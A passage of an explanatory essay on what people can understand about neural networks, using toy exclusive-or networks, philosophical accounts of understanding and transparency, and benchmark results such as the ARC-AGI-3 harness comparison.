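# What humans can understand about neural networks, from their internals and from their behaviour

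## What a trained network is, and why access to it is not understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple calculations. The input numbers might encode the pixels of a photograph, the stones on a Go board or the words of a question. The output numbers might encode the name of an object, a move or the next word of a reply. Programmers write the plan of the calculations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers that fill it in, which can run to billions. People with full access to a trained network can print all these numbers, run the network on any input, and still be unable to say how it does its job.

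### Layers, weights and training

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or *neuron*. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum including the bias is 0.87. The non-linear function is often the rectifier, r(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. With the rectifier, this neuron's activation is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

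Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take the network's input, those in each later layer take the activations of the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers, but anyone with a copy of the network can print their activations. Without the non-linear step, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had.

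Weights (biases included) stay fixed once training is over. Activations are new for every input.

Training needs examples and an *objective*, a formula that scores how far the network's output on an example is from what its makers want. The weights usually start out random. The network processes some examples, the objective scores its outputs, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would improve that score. The training procedure then nudges each weight in the better direction and repeats the process many times, without anyone deciding what a particular neuron should do.

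A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude, fits this description with a few additions. It takes in text as a row of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a table of weights turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for the word "bank" can depend on the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The second is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, that total equals the token's original numbers plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

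The model uses the final total to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The first stage of training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later stages, known as fine-tuning, adjust the same weights towards other objectives, such as producing answers that people rate highly.

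### Neurons, representations, features and circuits

Researchers describe the inside of a network at several scales. The smallest is the neuron, which has one activation per input, or per token in a language model. A *representation* is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode an input. This definition leaves open whether the pattern stands for something in the world.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as whether a photograph contains a curve or whether a sentence is in French. Networks often encode a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with two neurons, the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a direction on that plane is a fixed mixture of them, such as three parts of the first to one part of the second. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.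 Layers in large models have thousands of neurons, so the space has thousands of dimensions, but the distance along a direction is still a weighted sum of the activations.

Some features have a neuron roughly to themselves, but single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. A common hypothesis is that this happens because networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, though polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

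The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some researchers use it to mean a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, while others mean the part of the model that responds to that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things that have been called features. If "feature" refers only to the property, we can ask separately which properties a network encodes and where it encodes them.

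A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be neurons, directions or whole attention components, and the connections pass one part's result to the next. The *mechanism* of a behaviour is the internal parts and steps that produce it, and researchers usually describe it by drawing a circuit. The circuit they find may be only one of several contributors to the behaviour.

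### A short recipe and a long result

A trained network's weights and architecture fully specify what it will do on every possible input, as Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. So a complete description of any trained network already exists. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) asked why having this description gives people so little understanding.

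Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students on an ordinary course can follow those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. The gap between the length of the code and the number of weights has since widened. In February 2026, Karpathy's *microgpt* fitted everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of plain Python; he regards everything else as efficiency. That model has 4,192 weights, according to Julio in *Demystifying AI*, whereas large models have hundreds of billions. A few screens of code can therefore show how a network was made, but there may be no explanation of how it works that is much shorter than the weights themselves.

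Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short version of the second answer exists, and they compare two games to show why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known short list of rules. Any handful leaves out most of what makes good play, which is why centuries of instruction books have not captured the game. Image recognition looks more like Go. With the methods of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret.

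Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of what a trained network contains came from the world, and that the world is full of details that can't be derived from anything else. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No principle generates these details, so a network that copes with balloons and thousands of other things has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should look for understanding in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and they recommend the same change of focus to neuroscientists.

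I'd be wary of the word "short" here, and so, in effect, are they.

The recipe fits on a few screens only if the data is left out, and Lillicrap and Kording grant that nobody could take in the full set of training images by having it read aloud. Running Karpathy's 200 lines on different documents produces a different model, even though the training procedure is the same. Knowing the recipe helps a person build variants and predict roughly how they will turn out, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular network will do with an unusual request.

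A network can also be described in more detail than its recipe gives, without listing every weight. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review that also argues for describing networks by their recipe, cites work in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. That makes the list much shorter, but for a network with a hundred million weights it would still contain five million numbers.

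Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test was that anyone who had such a language could write a powerful network directly, without training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report a result that passes this test for very small networks. Following up a result from MIT, they asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307 points. The trained network in the MIT comparison scored 25, though it was probably a weak baseline. Two language models then translated one of Astra's networks into Python, and the translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

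But Breakout is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go, because a few rules, such as following the ball and moving under it, are enough to play it well. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no such rules readily available, Astra's attempts averaged 50% correct. Simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and ordinary training scored 97%. These results come from a three-day project with few runs, and digits were its only task of this kind, but they fit the 2019 argument.

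Reading trained weights also gave only a partial understanding. Given a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra worked out from the weights that there were nine holes and where they were. But it mistakenly thought the agent collected a mole by stepping on it. The agent actually has to stand there and use a separate action to whack it.

### Two networks that compute exclusive or

*Hyper-Representations* (2024) lists three ways to learn about a network: from its behaviour, from the factors that produced it, and from its weights. Lillicrap and Kording favour studying the factors that produced it. An example small enough to work through by hand shows how learning from behaviour compares with learning from weights.

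"Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has a place in the history of the field because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simple type then in use cannot compute it. A network with a hidden layer can, and in more than one way. Here are two, with r as the rectifier from above:

Network A: r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

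Network B: r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

Each network has two hidden neurons, one for each r, and outputs a weighted sum of their activations. The weights are 1 and −2 in A, and 1 and 1 in B. Jurafsky and Martin use the hidden neurons and weights of A but also apply r to the output, which would not change any of the values below.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: hidden activations | A: output | B: hidden activations | B: output |
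|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

Both networks compute exclusive or correctly on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s. Someone who had only those four results, which are *behavioural evidence*, could not tell A from B. But at (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, and at (2, 0), A outputs 0 and B outputs 2. Neither network is wrong there, because exclusive or is defined only for 0s and 1s. If the makers wanted particular outputs for these other inputs, the four tests did not specify them.

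The weights, which are *internal evidence*, separate the two networks at once. Both hidden neurons in A add the inputs together, so A's output depends on nothing but their sum: it climbs from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2. B's hidden neurons subtract one input from the other, and its output is the distance between them. The representations differ accordingly. A has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its hidden layer keeps no trace of which input was the 1. B keeps that, and loses the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1). (Scores of representational similarity try to put a number on such differences.)

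A fifth test could also have told A and B apart, if its input was well chosen. A little algebra on the formulas shows which inputs would work. A and B agree everywhere on the edges of the square whose corners are the four original inputs, and disagree everywhere inside it, most of all at the centre. A tester could therefore try a thousand points along the edges without finding a difference, but any single point inside would reveal one. Reading the weights showed where to test, though a tester who chose points at random from the whole square would also have found the difference.

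Both routes are harder in a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, so any set of tests is a sparse sample. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with the same results on such a sample may work very differently, one by a method that carries over to new cases and the other by a shortcut that fails on them. Weights can also mislead, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling the bias and all the incoming weights of a hidden neuron in A, then halving its outgoing weight, leaves the output unchanged for every input.

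### Predicting, explaining and changing

People who try to understand a network usually want to do at least one of three things: predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, explain why it did what it did, or change something it does without damaging the rest of its behaviour. Philosophers disagree about which of these counts as understanding, but as practical aims they are easy to tell apart, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

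Someone who tests A at enough points can draw its graph and predict further outputs well without knowing about its two hidden neurons. An explanation of an output refers to those neurons. For example, A gives 0 at (1, 1) because its second hidden neuron becomes active when the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, and then subtracts twice the excess.

Explaining a behaviour does not guarantee control over it either. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify a mechanism in a large model, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to control that behaviour reliably by altering the mechanism, partly because other components can compensate for the change.

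Knowing how the small networks work does help with changing them. Suppose their owner wants "inclusive or" instead, so that (1, 1) also gives 1 and the other three answers stay the same. In A, changing the output weight of −2 to −1 is enough. In B, no change to the output weights can work, because the hidden activations for (1, 1) and (0, 0) are the same, so the output layer must give both inputs the same answer. The edit has to be made a layer earlier, by changing the weight on x₂ in B's first hidden neuron from −1 to 0. The four original test results are identical for both networks, so nobody could tell from them which edit is right.

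## What philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by understanding a computing system

Someone who knows that network A adds its inputs and network B subtracts one from the other seems to understand the networks better than someone who has only a printout of their weights. But it is hard to say what this extra knowledge is, since everything about A and B follows from the printout. Cognitive scientists and philosophers have proposed several answers, and A and B are small enough for us to test each answer on them by hand.

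### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level is the procedure, including how the system represents its input. The *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Marr illustrated the first level with a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total regardless of the order in which the cashier rings up the items, and the laws of arithmetic explain this without reference to the machine's insides.

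On the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, A and B solve the same problem by different procedures. Rescaling A's weights so that every output stays the same changes the implementation but arguably not the procedure. On other inputs, A and B often give different outputs, so over all pairs of numbers they solve different problems. To describe a network at the computational level, we therefore first have to decide which inputs count.

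Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from the training objective, which is the part of a language model that people understand best. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did. When it had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51% of simple ciphers when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but the researchers predicted a surprising error from the training objective without looking inside the model or learning how it counts.

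Ku and colleagues study the algorithmic level with methods from psychology, which has always had to infer procedures from behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3 rated how similar pairs of musical notes are. Its ratings fell as the notes moved apart in pitch and rose again at the octave, so the spatial map that fits them best is a helix, as it is for people. GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours reproduced the colour wheel. Models that take images as well as text easily found an object that differed from the rest in one feature. They did worse when the target was defined by a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, and worse still as the number of other objects grew. This pattern suggests that a system processes many items at once and mixes up their features.

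This kind of evidence narrows down the possible procedures, but rarely to just one. For example, a model that had learned from what people write about octaves might rate notes the way people do, regardless of what its activations looked like.

At the implementation level, researchers study neurons and circuits directly. They look for activations that correlate with some property of the input, then change those activations to see whether the output depends on them. One method for making these changes, activation patching, replaces the activations at a chosen place in the network. Researchers have used it to identify "induction heads", attention components that help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

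Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two lower levels. For example, the statement that A's second hidden neuron becomes active when the sum of the inputs exceeds 1 describes both a step in the procedure and a part of the network.

### What the owner of a network can see

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge people may have about a system, whereas Marr's levels distinguish the questions they can ask about it. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system follows. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

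Scientists can have one of these without the others. Cosmologists had two standard software packages for the same calculation, and they found coding errors only by comparing the results. They knew the algorithm but not how the code carried it out. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in memory, and an engineer could study both the algorithm and the code without finding that fault.

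A trained network involves one algorithm that adjusted the weights and another that the finished weights carry out. The owner knows the first. As for the second, Creel holds that an owner can trace every neuron's response to a new image and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Her standard for structural transparency requires knowing how the parts combine to produce the result, which is more than being able to read the code. A map of thousands of tiny, similar parts doesn't provide that knowledge.

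| Form of transparency | Owner of network A | Owner of a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Knows the procedure: the output rises until the inputs sum to 1, then falls | Knows the training procedure, but not the procedure the network learned |
| Structural | Knows which neuron produces the rise and which the fall | Can trace any single calculation, but not say how the parts combine |
| Run | Can record everything | Can record every activation, but may not know what is in the training data |

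The last entry matters because training data can contain things people don't expect. Researchers at Google altered images of random noise step by step until a network confidently classified them as dumbbells. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, probably because few if any of the training pictures showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency. It exposed a fact about the data but did not show which neurons to change. In such cases engineers usually retrain the network on better pictures.

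Creel also discusses LIME, a tool that explains one decision at a time. It varies the input slightly, records how a classifier responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the responses. A doctor might learn that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. This list describes how the diagnostic system behaves for similar patients, although the system didn't produce the list itself. For B, LIME would show that near the input (1, 0) the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Near (0, 1) it would show the opposite. Both results are correct, but a person could collect many of them before realising that B measures a distance.

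### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

Researchers who train a network on medical records usually want to understand disease, not the network itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. She accepts that ignorance of a network's inner workings limits how well we understand the network, but argues that what mainly limits our ability to understand other things with it is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

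Her argument begins with a much simpler model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the board ended up segregated. This showed how segregation *could* arise, but to show that real neighbourhoods became segregated this way, researchers needed evidence about why people move. Knowing whether Schelling had used coins or a computer would not have helped them. Some limited evidence about why people move appeared in the early 1990s.

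Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque:

- One learned from photographs to recognise melanoma. The link is strong, because doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer.
- The "deep patient" network learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 medical conditions. The link is weaker. The network did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, for which doctors screen routinely, and this suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
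- The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Shown five pictures of each person and asked to tell a gay person from a straight one, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles, so the link to hormones is very weak.

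Since the opacity is the same and the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference.

This comparison supports half of her claim. It varies the link and holds opacity constant, so it can show that the link matters, but not how much more anyone would understand if the networks were less opaque.

Her critics also attack the analogy she uses for the other half, in which a climate scientist whose program computes factorials needn't know which of two standard methods it uses. This is true only because the scientist already knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable definition for recognising handwritten digits. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no short rule gives the right label for each. Digit recognition lacks the functional transparency, in Creel's sense, that the factorial example assumes.

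Sullivan thinks the makers of a network know enough about it from how they trained and tested it, and from tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification. She does not claim that a complete black box would be good enough. Critics reply that a saliency map covers only one image at a time. Some widely used methods for making these maps also failed a basic check of whether the map depends on what the network has learned. As for training, researchers have shown that the same kind of network that does well on new images can also memorise a training set with randomly shuffled labels. Theory at the time did not explain why it memorises in one case and learns something general in the other, and the explanation is still incomplete.

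The dispute is partly about how much "understanding" has to include. Opaque networks can make accurate predictions, suggest possible causes and give researchers something to investigate. Sullivan is right if any of these counts as understanding, but few people would have disagreed with her. If understanding means being able to explain why a patient fell ill, the networks don't provide it, and critics argue that opacity is part of the reason. A network may predict accurately by using a feature that has nothing to do with the illness, and its owner cannot rule this out without knowing which features it uses.

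A hallway lamp shows how the two kinds of ignorance interact. The lamp has a switch at each end of the hall and is on when exactly one switch is up. A and B both predict the lamp perfectly, but neither explains it, because the explanation lies in the wiring, which is Sullivan's point. If sliders that can stop halfway replace the switches, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0 when both sliders are at the middle, so at most one of them is still a good model of the lamp. Only an experiment on the lamp can show which, if either, is. But someone who had neither read A and B nor tested them at that point would have no reason to think of the experiment.

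None of this undermines Sullivan's claims that a model needs evidence linking it to the world and that many of its details are irrelevant to what scientists learn from it. The claim that opacity is a minor obstacle holds when people already know what the model should be detecting, as they largely do with moles. It is weakest when they hope the network has found something new. Sullivan suggests that the melanoma network could reveal visual patterns unknown to doctors, but doctors cannot investigate such a pattern until someone works out what it is.

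### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

To find out what a network has learned, a person has to explain the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to do this by finding mechanisms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to belong to the field.

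The explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network and its output probabilities, not the surrounding software that picks tokens, runs searches or calls other programs. It must be *ontic*, referring to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, following the process from input to output step by step without gaps. It must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that an observation could show it to be wrong.

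The earlier explanation of why A outputs 0 at (1, 1), which traced the result to A's second hidden neuron, meets all four conditions. The explanation "A outputs 0 there because its makers wanted exclusive or" fails the third, since it gives a purpose but no steps. The explanation of GPT-4's counting errors also fails the third, because it goes straight from the training objective to the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the definition to mark out a field, and they do not regard explanations outside it as useless.

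They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the network. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires the intermediate steps to match as well. A third network that computes exclusive or makes the difference concrete:

Network C: 1 − r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − r(1 − x₁ − x₂)

C subtracts the distance between the sum of the inputs and 1 from 1. When neither input is negative, its output is identical to A's. C's formula, offered as an explanation of A, would therefore pass every behavioural test on such inputs, which makes it behaviourally faithful. But it is explanatorily unfaithful, because the hidden activations differ. At (0, 0), both of A's hidden neurons are at 0, while C's second hidden neuron is at 1.

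The stricter standard makes sense only if the network contains something definite for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, because a network that handles new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and its internal steps are in effect an explanation of its answers. They admit that people might not be able to follow this explanation, because the network could use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. The field depends on such concepts being few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they are, but do not define the conjecture's key terms or argue for it.

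### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both seem to meet the four conditions and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with a real case in which two teams analysed the same model and proposed incompatible mechanisms. The paper takes criteria for such cases from the philosophy of science.

The first criterion is accuracy, which is how probable the observations are if the explanation is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for observations that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. Simplicity has at least three measures, which may rank explanations differently: the number of assumptions an explanation makes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it.

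A further criterion rewards explanations that tie observations together. Its score is

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

where E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are now observations. The top line is the probability E gives to all of them together, and the bottom line treats each one separately. Suppose E states only that A's output depends on the sum of the inputs, and leaves it equally likely that the output for a sum of 1 is 0 or 1. Then E gives a probability of ½ to an output of 1 at (0, 1), and the same at (1, 0). But the two outputs must be equal, so the probability that both are 1 is also ½, where separate treatment would give ¼. The ratio is 2, and the score with logarithms to base 2 is 1 bit.

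Good explanations should also be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc is accuracy and k is complexity, so that no small edit increases this difference. An explanation with an unnecessary clause fails this test because deleting the clause reduces complexity without reducing accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that appeal to general laws about networks over those that describe one network at a time.

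By these criteria, they find that work on circuits tests causes well but is poor at connecting one circuit with another, and that it has produced few general laws. They rate compact proofs more highly. In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance, and judge the explanation by how strong the guarantee is and how little computation the proof takes. A proof that A's output never exceeds 1 is a small, similar example. Nobody could check every pair of numbers, but a person who knows how the output depends on the sum can prove it in one line. No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

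The criteria help us choose between A's formula and C's as explanations of A only if we observe hidden activations. If we observe only outputs on non-negative inputs, the two formulas are equally accurate, and a small difference in length would be a weak reason to believe one over the other.

### What remains unclear

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write as if each network had one ideal explanation, though they accept that the level of detail people need depends on what they want to do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling one of these the true level, and Williams and colleagues expect the same to hold for networks. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into candidate features. Depending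 on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this variation as a defect, which assumes that there is a correct number of features to find.

Even A has two reasonable decompositions. Because both hidden neurons compute the same sum, a person can describe A as computing one sum and producing an output that rises and then falls as that sum increases. This description is better for predicting outputs. Someone who wants to make A compute inclusive or needs the description with two neurons, because the edit changes the weight on one of them.

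It is also unclear what settles the meaning of an internal part. Among the four original inputs, A's second hidden neuron is active only at (1, 1), so it might stand for "both inputs are 1" or for "the sum exceeds 1". At (2, 0) it is active as well. On the first reading the neuron is then in error, and on the second it is correct. The weights fix when the neuron is active, but philosophers disagree about what else would make one reading right. (Researchers have proposed tests for whether an activation pattern represents anything at all.)

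Williams and colleagues also object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals. Behavioural studies identify the phenomena that need explaining, and researchers can use a system's pattern of errors to rule out some mechanisms before examining its internals.

### One thing or several

These accounts don't settle the disagreement about whether understanding is one thing that comes in degrees or several things, each of which someone can have without the others. The best argument for a single scale is based on compression. On this view, to understand some observations is to have a short description from which one could reproduce them, and a shorter or more accurate description means more understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are sympathetic to this view, but they note that a compressed computer file is short and accurate and doesn't help anyone understand its contents. Their own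 criteria don't form a single scale either, because accuracy often has to be traded against simplicity.

Creel holds that her three forms of transparency can each occur without the others, and partial knowledge of A can similarly give someone one ability without another. A tester who has only A's graph can give the output at (0.3, 0.9), which is 0.8, but doesn't know how to change A to compute inclusive or. An editor who knows only A's output weights and its hidden activations at the four original inputs can make that change but can't give the output at (0.3, 0.9), so neither person simply understands A better than the other.

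Someone who grasped A's formula would have both abilities, as defenders of a single scale could point out. But nobody is close to understanding a large model that well, and the rankings conflict among people with partial knowledge. It therefore seems better to treat understanding as several things, each of which comes in degrees. Understanding the world with a model remains separate even from complete understanding of the model, since a person who knew everything about A would still have to look at the hallway lamp to find out how it is wired.

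## Tests of what one model can do

Most of what people know about large models comes from testing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, and a model's score is often the share of tasks it gets right. The score measures the model's *performance* on that test, but readers usually want to know about its *capability*, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish performance from competence. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models because a model may fail a test of an ability it has, owing to the question's wording or the evaluation method.

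A score can also flatter a model, which may guess the right option or repeat an answer from its training data.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games won. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used the same games both times but changed the harness, the software that passes information between a game and a model.

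The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but when the settings match, the gap is still more than 35 percentage points in every case:

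| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra now support it.

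So Astra's 62.7% was not the limit of what it could do, but both scores are useful. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests all models under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future system with general intelligence should cope with those conditions. A company planning to use Astra with its memory features would learn more from the 99.9%. A claim about capability based on either score needs to include the test conditions. Leaving them out has already caused confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

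Human scores also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

A single score gives little idea of where a model will fail next. One way to predict its failures is to start from what its training rewarded. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this approach to predict errors and then tested for them. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29, the earlier example of explanation at Marr's computational level, comes from this study.

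The idea comes partly from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later. The related scrub jay depends much less on hidden food. Someone who knew only this would expect the nutcracker to have the better spatial memory, and experiments have found that it does. For a language model, the corresponding facts are its objective (predicting the next word), its data (text from the Internet) and its architecture.

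From these facts McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions, which should hold even for tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Models should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is. Bayes' rule shows where the second prediction comes from:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

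The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. To use invented numbers, suppose a model's count favours 29 over 30 by 2 to 1, but 30 is five times as common in text. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 2 for 30, the wrong answer. If the count had favoured 29 by 1,000 to 1, the odds would have been 200 to 1 for 29, the right answer. On this account, the error should shrink as a model gets better at the task.

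McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it was not. It translated into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%. It correctly gave 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

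The pairs make this convincing because both halves require about the same work, so the difficulty of the task can't easily explain the gap. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the models made mistakes, so the percentages are a poor measure of everyday accuracy. They also analysed only the first stage of training and left fine-tuning for later. Their figures are for models from 2023 and are now out of date, but the method is still useful because anyone can repeat the tests on a new model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an addendum to the project, examined the same question in o1, a later OpenAI model.

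### Putting tasks and models on the same scales

McCoy and colleagues could predict which of two similar tasks a model would do better, but they did not try to estimate its chance of answering a particular question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this chance in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate what each question demands, then estimate how much of each demand a model can meet.

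They wrote 18 rating scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without calling for more skill. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in a thousand at level 4.

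GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, and agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

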